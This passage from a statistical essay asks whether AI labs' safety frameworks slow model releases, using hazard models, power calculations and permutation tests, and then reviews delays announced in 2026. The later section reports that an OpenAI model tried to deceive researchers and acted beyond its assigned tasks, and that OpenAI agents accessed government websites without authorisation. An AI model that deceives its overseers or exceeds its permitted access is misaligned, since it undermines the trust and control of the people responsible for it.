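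Labs can also change a launch date because they are about to adopt a framework. A lab might release a model early, before the new rules apply, which raises its release rate before adoption, lowers it afterwards and exaggerates any slowdown. Or it might hold the model until the framework is out, which has the opposite effect. The event table shows no sign of early releases. The five adopters released nothing in the 400 recorded lab-days within 90 days before their adoption dates. At the average rate without a framework, they would have made about two releases. A result that low would happen by chance about one time in seven, and three of the labs had only just made their first recorded release, so this is only weak evidence that labs held models back.

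The standard treatment of this problem is the timing-of-events model of the economists Jaap Abbring and Gerard van den Berg, whose 2003 paper, according to Deaner and Ku, introduced the no-anticipation condition to the study of durations. It describes the wait for the treatment and the wait for the outcome together. For a lab with recorded traits $x$ that adopts on day $s$, the hazards of adoption and release are

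$$\theta_S(t) = \lambda_S(t)\,\phi_S(x)\,V_S, \qquad \theta_T(t) = \lambda_T(t)\,\phi_T(x)\,V_T\,\delta^{\,I(t > s)}$$

where $I(t>s)$ is 1 after adoption and 0 before it. $V_S$ and $V_T$ are the lab's unrecorded tendencies to adopt and to release. They may be correlated, which is how the model allows for selection. The framework's effect is $\delta$. Selection and effect leave different patterns, because a lab that adopts early and is fast by nature is fast both before and after day $s$, while $\delta$ applies only after it.

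This works only if a lab does not act on its adoption date before the date arrives. The release hazard on day $t$ must therefore be the same for every adoption date later than $t$. The model allows labs to know that they will probably adopt a framework at some point, and allows some to be likelier to adopt than others. But a jobseeker who hears that a training course starts in two weeks may turn down work until then, which would bias the estimated effect of the course. The assumption is less plausible for AI labs than for jobseekers, since labs set the date themselves and can match it to a launch. The Seoul signatories also knew their deadline about nine months ahead.

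Five adopters are too few to estimate the full model. A cruder remedy is to drop the 30 days on either side of each adoption date, which removes 300 lab-days and the doubtful pair of Gemini 1.5 entries and lowers the raw hazard ratio from 2.0 to 1.9. This protects against launches timed close to adoption, but not against a lab that changed its procedures at Seoul and published nine months later. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) offers a way to assess how large the two problems would together have to be to overturn a result. Treating them together makes sense because anticipation distorts the period an analyst would use to judge the trends.

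### When rivals react

Every comparison so far has relied on the assumption that one lab's framework does not affect other labs. Deaner and Ku make this a condition of their method, though they allow reactions within the treated group. King and Lenox thought this condition might not have held in the chemical industry. One of their readings of the −9 points is that Responsible Care worked but appeared to fail, because it improved non-members more than members by drawing outside critics' attention to the firms that had not joined.

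AI labs watch each other closely. A release may push rivals to bring theirs forward, or persuade them to wait until the attention fades. An analyst can represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily changes the rate of later ones:

$$\lambda_i(t) = Y_i(t)\left[a_i\lambda_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i(t)} + \sum_{j \ne i}\ \sum_{t_{jk} < t} \alpha\,e^{-\kappa(t - t_{jk})}\right]$$

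Here $t_{jk}$ is the date of lab $j$'s $k$th release. Each release adds $\alpha$ to every rival's hazard, and the addition fades at rate $\kappa$. Over time, this produces $\eta = \alpha/\kappa$ extra releases per rival. If a release adds 0.01 per day at first and the effect fades over about 30 days, $\eta$ is 0.3. Such a model is usually called self-exciting because releases in the industry lead to more releases. A lab's last release tends to lower that lab's own hazard for a while, which the terms for time since the last release can capture.

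Take an industry of two labs with the same underlying rate $\mu$. One adopts a framework that cuts its own underlying rate by 20 percent. The average release rates then satisfy

$$r_A = 0.8\mu + \eta\,r_B, \qquad r_B = \mu + \eta\,r_A$$

| Effect of one lab's release on the other | Adopter's rate, compared with before | Rival's rate, compared with before | Adopter's rate divided by rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
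| None | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 extra releases | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 fewer releases | 0.71 | 1.09 | 0.66 |

If one lab's releases prompt the other to release, the rival slows down along with the adopter, and comparing the two understates the framework's effect. If the labs avoid each other's launches, the rival releases more as the adopter releases less, so the comparison overstates the effect. In every row, the two labs together release 10 percent less than before. A reader interested in the pace of the whole industry would want that total, which a comparison between labs cannot provide.

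Adding the Hawkes term holds rivals' past releases fixed, so $\beta$ becomes the framework's direct effect on the lab that adopted it. But the framework also caused some of those releases and prevented others. To estimate the full effect, the analyst has to simulate the industry with and without frameworks, letting labs react to each other's releases in both cases.

Reactions are also hard to distinguish from coincidences. New chips or a published training method could lead several labs to release in the same month without any of them reacting to another. If $\lambda_0(t)$ can take any shape, it will absorb all such clusters and leave no variation for estimating $\alpha$, so the baseline has to be smooth, perhaps with one level per quarter. Even with a smooth baseline, the data provide little evidence of reactions. Among the 22 releases in the 2025 comparison, there were two days on which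 two labs released. Random timing would produce two or more such days about one time in seven, and one of the two involves a doubtful xAI date.

### A comparison between survivors

Assigning frameworks to labs at random would solve these problems, but the hazard ratio would still have a flaw, which the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made famous in a 2010 commentary. A hazard on day 90 describes only the units that have had no event by day 90. *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios* (Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen, 2018) explains that if a treatment changes which units get that far, the treated and untreated groups stop being comparable, even in a randomised trial.

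The fast and slow labs in the earlier example average 30 and 120 days between releases. Suppose a framework is assigned at random and cuts every lab's hazard by exactly 20 percent.

| Days since last release | Hazard ratio among labs still waiting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.84 |
| 60 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0.89 |

The framework delays fast labs, so by day 90 more of them have yet to release in the framework group than in the other group. These labs raise the framework group's hazard, even though the framework itself has not weakened.

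Hernán's example was a trial of hormone therapy for women, in which the hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) tested how much hidden differences between patients could contribute to such a fall. They simulated trials of a treatment that doubled the hazard, in which half the patients had an unrecorded susceptibility. The Cox model underestimated the treatment's effect by 18 percent on the log scale when susceptibility multiplied the hazard by 5, and by 38 percent when the factor was 10. The harmful treatment looked protective in later years only when the factor was 20 or more, which is almost never seen in real studies.

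The objection is correct, but it often matters less than its fame suggests. The bias was also small when fewer than 15 percent of patients had the event, never exceeding 18 percent in any year even with a tenfold susceptibility. That offers little reassurance for a study of AI labs, where nearly every gap ends in a release, as 45 of the 54 in the event table already have.

The basic Andersen–Gill model avoids this bias because labs stay in its risk set after each release. The main model here doesn't avoid it, because it adjusts for the time since the last release. A frailty term helps if it describes the hidden differences well, but it also changes what the hazard ratio means. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* notes that a population's hazard ratio can even lie outside the range of its subgroups' ratios. Statisticians still disagree about whether the hazard ratio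 has a causal meaning, a question Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) take up in *How to interpret hazard ratios*.

Fortunately there is a simple alternative, which is to report how many major releases a lab would make in a year with a framework and without one:

$$E\left[N^{(1)}(365)\right] - E\left[N^{(0)}(365)\right]$$

Both averages include every lab, whatever it has released so far. In the invented example, the average falls from 7.6 releases a year to 6.1, a cut of exactly 20 percent. This figure is also easier to understand than a hazard ratio. *Standardised survival probabilities* makes the same case in medicine, where a hazard ratio doesn't show how many patients a treatment helps.

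In the real comparison, which covers February to December 2025, the five adopters made 3.8 major releases per lab per year and the other three labs made 2.4. The difference is 1.4, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.1 if releases are independent. This comparison fixes the problem of survivors but not the other problems.

### What an outside date can buy

Most of these difficulties would shrink if something unrelated to a lab's plans determined when its commitment began. US drug regulation offers an example of such an outside date. A 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, set deadlines for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. Comparing quick reviews with slow ones would reveal little about the effect of haste, because difficult drugs take longer to review. But a deadline depends on the application date, and reviewers can't postpone it because a drug worries them.

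*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that new drugs the FDA approved close to a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems once on the market, according to Pink Sheet's summary, *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* If reviewers hurry as a deadline approaches, the hazard of approval jumps at a time unrelated to the particular drug, so any matching jump in later safety problems is good evidence that haste caused harm.

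It is not proof, because the law sets the deadline but not which drugs are still undecided when it arrives, and those may be the hard cases. It would help to compare them with drugs that, before the law existed, had been under review for just as long. The FDA was preparing a rebuttal when the study came out.

The dates on which the EU and Californian duties began look like natural candidates for the same role. They are weaker than they seem:

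- The big American labs already had frameworks by then, so a study of those dates would measure the effect of legal force and not of adoption.
- Each law reached the labs it covers on a single day, so whatever else happened in the industry that month gets mixed in.
- Everyone knew the dates in advance, so labs had time to move launches to either side of them.
- Both laws impose other duties too, such as reporting serious incidents, which might affect releases on their own.

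California's law covers only large developers, but far too few labs are near the size threshold for a useful comparison between those just above it and those just below it.

The best externally set date so far may be the French summit of February 2025, the deadline around which seven companies published their first frameworks. The governments that chose it can't have had any one lab's launch schedule in mind, so the companies' timing was much closer to accidental than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though their decision to sign at Seoul was not. Of the seven, however, only Meta and xAI are in the event table, and xAI launched Grok 3 a week later. Adding Microsoft, Amazon and the other companies that published that month would probably improve the study more than refining the model in any way. Statisticians have begun to combine instruments with difference-in-differences for repeated events, as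 in *Optimal Treatment Policy Estimation for Recurrent Events with a Competing Terminal Event* (2026), but these methods still require an instrument.

### Tests that should find nothing

Safety frameworks target a lab's most capable models, so an analyst can also check whether releases of its small models slow down after adoption. If they slow as much as flagship releases do, the cause is probably something broader, such as a shortage of chips or a change of strategy.

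Small models are an imperfect comparison group because labs often launch them together with large ones. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, six of OpenAI's eight models with "mini" or "nano" in their names share a date with a larger model. Whatever delays GPT-5 also delays GPT-5 mini. Some small models, such as GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had their own launches, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate. Small models can also be very capable. One of OpenAI's own record scores belongs to o1-mini, so a coder should use the framework's text, rather than model size, to decide which models it covers. Finally, large and small models share staff and chips, so a framework that delays a flagship could free people to finish a small model sooner. The small model's earlier release would then be an effect of the framework.

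A second test uses false adoption dates. The analyst pretends that each lab adopted its commitment six months earlier than it did, and refits the model using only data from before the true date. An apparent effect would mean that the labs' behavior was already changing before they adopted. Analysts can't currently run this test for most adopters, for the same reason they can't check those labs' earlier trends.

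A test with false adopters, in which labs are labeled as adopters at random, is more practical. In the 2025 comparison, five of eight labs had frameworks, and those five made 16 of the 22 releases. Of the 56 ways to choose five labs from the eight, 14 give a group that made at least 16 releases. Random labeling would therefore produce a difference at least this large, in the same direction, a quarter of the time.

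## How small an effect a dozen labs can reveal

Random labelling produced a difference at least as large as the observed one a quarter of the time. Either frameworks have little effect on releases or the record is too small to reveal their effect. A power calculation helps to judge the second possibility by estimating power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists.

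### How many releases the test needs

The usual formula comes from the statistician David Schoenfeld. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives it as

$$D = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\gamma})^2}{p(1-p)\,(\ln HR)^2}$$

$D$ is the number of events (here, releases) needed. $HR$ is the hazard ratio to detect, $p$ is the share of labs with a framework, $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false positives, and $1-\gamma$ is the power. Each $z$ is a point on the normal curve, 1.96 for a two-sided 5 percent test and 0.84 for 80 percent power. Zhang and Hattori note that the formula also works for repeated events, as long as each unit's events are independent of each other.

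The table assumes an even split, a constant hazard and a 55-day gap between releases without a framework. Anthropic's average gap in 2025 was 55 days, by Segreto's count.

| Hazard ratio | Average gap with a framework | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 days | 66 |
| 0.6 | 92 days | 121 |
| 0.7 | 79 days | 247 |
| 0.8 | 69 days | 631 |
| 0.9 | 61 days | 2,829 |
| 0.95 | 58 days | 11,933 |

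A framework that adds two weeks to every gap between releases gives a ratio of 55/69, or about 0.8. In the earlier example, where a framework delayed one release in ten by 30 days, the ratio was about 0.95.

The available counts are far too small for either. With Segreto's 67 flagship releases, the smallest slowdown the test can detect with 80 percent power is a hazard ratio of about 0.50, which means the gaps between releases double. With the 223 releases in Keenable's broad count, it is about 0.69, which would lengthen a 55-day gap by about 25 days.

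CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis power calculations* rearranges the formula to give the power for a fixed number of events:

$$\text{Power} = \Phi\left(|\ln HR|\sqrt{D\,p(1-p)} - z_{1-\alpha/2}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a hazard ratio of 0.8, the power is 15 percent with 67 releases and 38 percent with 223. At the pace of early 2026, Segreto's seven labs would need more than a decade to reach 631 releases.

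Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 67 releases, a slowdown is significant only if the estimated hazard ratio is below 0.62, which corresponds to a delay of at least 34 days. If the true delay is two weeks, any statistically significant estimate of a slowdown will therefore be more than double the true value.

Assuming a constant hazard makes these figures somewhat pessimistic. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the days since the last release, two extra weeks correspond to a hazard ratio of 0.64. Detecting that effect takes 153 releases, which is still more than twice Segreto's count.

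### Why the labs make it harder

A release counts towards $D$ only if some labs had a framework on that date and others did not. In the earlier comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the 24 releases met this condition.

Uneven groups raise the requirement further, and Schoenfeld's formula handles them poorly when the effect is large. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) in effect replaces $p$ with the share of events expected from the treated group. With seven labs and a hazard ratio of 0.5, Schoenfeld's formula requires 81 releases whether five labs have frameworks or two. The revised formula requires 67 if five have them and 118 if two do. The second number is higher because the two slowed labs would contribute only one release in six.

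Adjusting for differences between the groups requires still more events. Yang and colleagues measure how much the groups' estimated chances of being treated overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a randomised trial. By their formula, an evenly split study with a moderate overlap of 0.69 needs 25 percent more events, and one with a poor overlap of 0.58 needs twice as many. Adopters and other labs may barely overlap in computing power, and if they don't overlap at all, no number of releases is enough to adjust for that difference.

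Releases by the same lab also carry overlapping information. If labs differ in their underlying pace, ten releases by OpenAI mostly show again and again that OpenAI is fast. Zhang and Hattori review a correction that, for a ratio near 1, multiplies the required number of events by roughly

$$1 + \nu m$$

where $\nu$ is the frailty variance and $m$ the average number of events per unit. Segreto's labs average 9.6 releases each. With a frailty variance of 0.25, the factor is 3.4, so 67 releases are worth about 20 independent ones.

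Waiting for more releases runs into a limit. With $G$ labs, the value of the record in independent releases is

$$\frac{D}{1 + \nu D/G}$$

which can never exceed $G/\nu$. For a dozen labs and a frailty variance of 0.25, the limit is 48, enough to detect a ratio of about 0.45. A comparison between a dozen labs could therefore run for decades and still miss a framework that lengthened gaps by half. Comparing each lab with itself avoids the limit, but needs labs with long records both before and after adoption.

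Zhang and Hattori simulated trials whose planners ignored frailty. They sized the trials to have 80 percent power to detect a ratio of 0.8. With a frailty variance of 0.3, the true power was 56 percent, even though the trials had 281 patients with only two or three events each.

### Why clustered standard errors fail

Researchers usually account for related releases from the same lab with clustered standard errors, such as those from the sandwich formula, but these need many labs to work well. In *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016) simulated trials of a treatment with no effect in six clusters, such as hospitals. One common method with uncorrected clustered errors gave a false positive 18.5 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. With a correction for small samples, the rate stayed below 5.2 percent.

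They also reanalysed a real trial of blood transfusion policies in six hospitals. The same method gave a p-value of 0.01 without the correction and 0.15 with it.

Cox models can also produce too many false positives when there are few clusters. *Improving sandwich variance estimation for marginal Cox analysis of cluster randomized trials* (Wang, Turner and Li, 2022) found false positive rates that sometimes exceeded 20 percent in simulations with 6 to 30 clusters. All nine corrections tested helped, but none worked reliably with six clusters of very uneven size. Release counts are also uneven across AI labs, with OpenAI alone accounting for 63 of Keenable's 223 releases.

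In the 2025 comparison, the formula underestimates the variation among the three labs without frameworks because it measures how much they vary around their own average, which is fitted to those same labs' totals. With a single lab in a group, the deviation is exactly zero. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

A simple correction is to divide by one fewer lab in each group and use the t distribution with six degrees of freedom (eight labs minus two averages). This widens the robust interval from 0.85–3.0 to 0.63–4.1, which happens to match the interval for independent releases.

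Adding more comparison labs does not make up for having few adopters. Alvarez and Ferman (2023), in *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, point out that with few treated units the estimate does not converge to the true effect. The estimate would still include the effects of whatever else happened to Meta after February 2025.

### Shuffling the adoption dates

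The earlier test with randomly labelled adopters is a permutation test, which doesn't use standard errors. To apply it to the full record, the analyst shuffles the adoption dates among the labs and refits the model each time. The p-value is the share of all arrangements, including the real one, that give an estimate at least as extreme as the real estimate.

The event table has five adoption dates and four labs that never adopted, which can be arranged in 15,120 ways. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/15,120. Much of that precision is illusory, since Meta and xAI adopted a week apart and swapping them changes almost nothing. In a period when no lab changes status, only the choice of adopters matters, and the smallest one-sided p-value with $G_1$ adopters among $G$ labs is

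$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{G}{G_1}} = \frac{G_1!\,(G-G_1)!}{G!}$$

| Labs | Adopters | Arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 5 | 56 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 12 | 6 | 924 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The two-sided values are double the one-sided ones, as Hagemann recommends in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018). Hagemann found that a test of this kind performs well with only three treated and three untreated clusters, but with so few, only the most extreme arrangement can reach 5 percent. The first row compares Meta's change in pace with the changes at Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, a comparison that cannot produce a significant result.

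Simple shuffling assumes that every lab was equally likely to adopt on every date. *Randomization Tests in Observational Studies with Staggered Adoption of Treatment* (Shaikh and Toulis, 2019) relaxes this assumption by fitting a Cox model to the adoption times and weighting the labs by their estimated chances of adopting first. The p-value then cannot be smaller than the weight of the lab that actually adopted first. If the model gave Anthropic a 30 percent chance of adopting first, the p-value could not fall below 0.30. Five adoptions are also very few for estimating those chances.

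Even so, the simple version is a useful benchmark. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) argues that if a result would not be significant even under random assignment, the data contain no strong evidence of an effect unless we make other strong assumptions. The 2025 comparison is not significant even if we treat assignment as random.

### When one group has no releases

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made no releases in 441 lab-days before adoption and 24 in 2,129 lab-days after it. If the hazard ratio is $r$ and the baseline is constant, the probability that all 24 fall after adoption is

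$$L(r) = \left(\frac{2129\,r}{2129\,r + 441}\right)^{24}$$

This keeps rising towards 1 as $r$ grows, so no finite ratio fits best. *A Statistical Note on Analyzing and Interpreting Individual-Level Epidemiological Data* (Yoneoka and Saito, 2015) describes this problem, known as monotone likelihood. Software may report an enormous ratio or stop with a warning.

Firth's correction adds a small penalty to the log-likelihood:

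$$\ln L_F = \ln L + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln |I|$$

$I$ is the information, which measures how precisely the data determine the estimate. It shrinks towards zero as the ratio runs off to infinity, so the penalty pulls the estimate back. For these three labs, the correction has the same effect as adding half a release to each group:

$$\frac{24.5/2129}{0.5/441} \approx 10$$

The 95 percent interval runs from 1.4 to about 1,300. The Andersen–Gill model, which uses only the three informative releases, gives a corrected ratio of 3.5, with an interval from 0.34 to about 470. Firth's method makes the estimate finite, but the data are still too sparse to make it precise. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality* reports a similar case among HIV patients, with a corrected ratio of 7.6 and an interval from 0.73 to 1,041.

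The correction is worth using even when no group is empty. *Analysis of recurrent events in cluster randomised trials* cites research supporting its use when a model has six or fewer events per coefficient. The 2025 comparison with five bands for the time since the last release has 22 releases and five coefficients, or 4.4 releases per coefficient.

The other option is a Bayesian prior, and Firth's penalty is itself equivalent to one, as *Using threshold Cox models to estimate change points in exposure-response relationships* notes. *Bayesian models for survival data of clinical trials* (2019) describes a sceptical prior, which centres the log hazard ratio on zero with a variance of $4/n_0$, where $n_0$ is the number of events that would carry as much information as the prior. A prior that puts 95 percent of its weight on hazard ratios between 0.5 and 2 carries as much information as 32 releases.

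| Method, using the three informative releases | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | infinite | no finite upper limit |
| Firth's correction | 3.5 | 0.34 to 470 |
| Sceptical prior worth 4 releases | 1.9 | 0.4 to 9 |
| Sceptical prior worth 32 releases | 1.1 | 0.6 to 2.2 |

The last row looks precise only because the prior has ten times the weight of the data. An analyst who uses a prior should state how much weight it has relative to the data and show the result for several prior widths, as *Bayesian Survival Modelling of University Outcomes* (2014) does with a different family of priors.

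### Planting a known delay

These formulas each cover one difficulty at a time. A simulation can combine them. *Simulating recurrent event data with hazard functions* uses one to plan a trial on falls among elderly people, whose risk changes over time. For AI labs it could work like this:

1. Keep the real labs, the dates on which they enter the record, their adoption dates and the closing date.
2. Give each lab a random multiplier $z_i$ with a mean of 1 and a variance of, say, 0.25.
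3. Go through the calendar one day at a time and let each lab release with the probability below.
4. After adoption, hold every release back by 14 days and start the next gap from the later date.
5. Fit the planned model and save the estimate, its interval and its p-value.
6. Repeat 5,000 times, then run the whole exercise again with no delay.

The daily probability is

$$1 - \exp\left(-z_i\,\lambda_0(t)\,g(u_i(t))\right)$$

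where $\lambda_0(t)$ rises over the calendar as the industry speeds up, and $g$ depends on the days since the lab's last release.

With no delay, about 5 percent of the tests should be significant. In 5,000 runs, the figure should usually fall between 4.4 and 5.6 percent, so 9 percent would mean the method is faulty. With the delay, about 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true effect. A 14-day hold doesn't produce a single hazard ratio, so it is better to estimate the effect on the number of releases per year. For a lab with 55 days between releases, the hold reduces that number from 6.6 to 5.3.

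It's also worth planting a delay that the hazard model should miss, like the earlier one in which testing overlapped with the training of the next AI model.

Even a method with a good reputation elsewhere needs this check. *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* simulated trials in which a few clusters adopt a treatment at different times. None of the common methods both avoided bias and kept the false positive rate at 5 percent.

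### What to fix before looking

Each choice in the next table can move the estimate, and each alternative is defensible.

| Choice | Main analysis | Alternatives to report |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | Lab's own best ECI score, from one saved version of the data | Named flagships; a minimum gain of one point |
| Adoption date | First publication | Seoul pledge; first finished version |
| Clock | Calendar, with time since the last release as a variable | Days since the last release |
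| Comparison labs | All labs under observation | Only labs that never adopt |

These choices allow 36 analyses. An analyst who tries them all and publishes one can probably find whichever result they want, a slowdown or a speed-up. The plan should therefore specify the main analysis, the test, the smallest effect of interest, and how to treat ties, doubtful dates and empty groups.

Past releases are public, so anyone writing such a plan now already has some idea of the answer. A plan is most convincing for releases that have not happened yet, but it should still cover the old data, if only to limit later adjustments.

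### Reporting the estimate, including a null result

All 36 results belong in the report, sorted by size, with the main one marked. They share most of their data, so 30 hazard ratios below 1 would not be 30 independent pieces of evidence. A permutation test can assess them together. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the adoption dates, recalculates all 36 ratios after each shuffle, and compares their median with the real median.

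*Cluster-Robust Inference* describes the number of clusters as more important to report than the number of observations, and recommends showing the estimate with each cluster left out. Here is a short version of that reporting for February to December 2025. The calculations are original, and the intervals assume that releases are independent.

| Analysis | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
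| Five adopters and three other labs | 1.6 | 0.63 to 4.1 |
| xAI dated from its finished framework | 1.4 | 0.61 to 3.4 |
| Without OpenAI | 1.4 | 0.51 to 3.7 |
| Without Alibaba | 2.1 | 0.62 to 7.3 |
| Without Mistral | 1.3 | 0.47 to 3.5 |
| Without OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.0 | 0.32 to 3.1 |

No row shows a slowdown, but every interval includes a ratio of 0.8, so the table can't rule out that safety frameworks slow releases by 20 percent. A fair summary might read: "Labs with frameworks released 1.6 times as often as labs without them, with an interval from 0.63 to 4.1. The study had about a 7 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent slowdown, and it can't separate the effect of the frameworks from other differences between the labs."

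To claim that frameworks have no important effect, an analyst has to decide in advance how large a slowdown would matter, then rule out slowdowns that large or larger. The *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary epidemiology institute, gives the formula for this one-sided test. If the true hazard ratio is 1, ruling out a drop of 20 percent or more in the release rate with 80 percent power requires 497 releases. With 67 releases, the analyst could expect to rule out only hazard ratios below about 0.54, which would mean gaps between releases at least 80 percent longer.

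## What is known about safety work delaying AI releases

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that uses hazard models or any other statistical method to test whether safety frameworks change the pace of AI releases. The existing evidence is indirect, and some of it is much better than the rest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Value for judging frameworks |
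|---|---|---|---|
| Release records of labs that adopted at near-accidental times | The average change in release pace | Whether rivals reacted | High, but no published study |
| A lab's dated announcement of a delay | That the lab held something back, and the reason it gave | What it would have done without a framework | Moderate |
| Accounts from staff and outside testers | Decisions that labs don't announce | How common they are | Low to moderate |
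| The text of a framework | What the lab promised | Whether the promise ever moved a date | Low |
| Forecasts of what a delay will do | A plausible size, if the forecaster's assumptions hold | What actually happened | Low |

A lab's announcement of a delay is most useful when the lab says which clause of its safety commitments made it wait, which safeguard was missing, and when it would otherwise have launched. No lab gave all three details in the cases below.

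### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. According to Beaumont, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

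GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. It scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Customers waiting for something better than GPT-6 Astra got it between 17 and 47 days late, depending on when in October the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched. It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is also better than GPT-6.1 Astra would have been.

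The effect of scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra on the gaps between releases depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI would have launched both models, with GPT-6.1 Astra in mid-October, the gaps would have been about 42 and 33 days instead of a single gap of 75 days. If GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would have made only one release either way, and it came about a month late. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, writes that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research. That makes the second possibility a little more likely, though Davis' note is only a short summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

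OpenAI's public statements refer to an internal safety bar and don't mention its framework. The model's faults, deception and unauthorised action, also match the framework's thresholds poorly, because they are failures of behaviour and the framework tracks capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the later launch, lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework may still have had some influence, since its 2025 version discusses safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

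OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both are tracked categories in OpenAI's framework. The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it presumably thinks it now has them. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour outside the tracked categories.

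A lab without a framework might well have made the same decision, because a model that lies about its work and opens apps without permission is a poor product. OpenAI was also under pressure. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

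### What Anthropic put off in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and news reports mixed them up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a paused release, but then reports that the company had delayed the model's training by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to the public release.

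*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the paragraph in which Amodei applies the six-week pause to pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The pause in releases is separate, and Amodei gives no length for it in the passage that Johnson quotes. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also distinguishes the two pauses and describes a further waiting period.

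| What Anthropic put off | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the model weights and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until the filters improve | Its misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | More testing, monitoring and controls |
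| Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days, as an experiment | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

Only the pause in general release directly affects the gaps between releases, and it is also the only delay whose length the public can't yet know. The pretraining delay could lengthen a gap in 2027, unless Anthropic uses the time to release models based on ones it has already pretrained. The 14-day wait restricts research but doesn't stop a lab from releasing the model immediately.

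Anthropic's framework doesn't seem to have required the pretraining delay. Amodei writes that the company "recently decided" to demand a higher standard before training the next generation, and that there had been no incident or credible concern about one. Since version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic has promised a delay only when it has a significant lead. That condition seems hard to meet if, as Amodei says, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

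It is also unclear what Anthropic would have done with those six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that Anthropic is also making other sacrifices. One of these, reassigning staff, may slow releases more than the delay itself. According to Nolan, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

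Mowshowitz (2026) offers a fair caution about all such accounts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

The delay's effect has been projected but not measured. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the six weeks isn't lost because research continues during the delay. The 14-day waiting period has a larger projected effect because it would apply to one model after another. If it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress,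 it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

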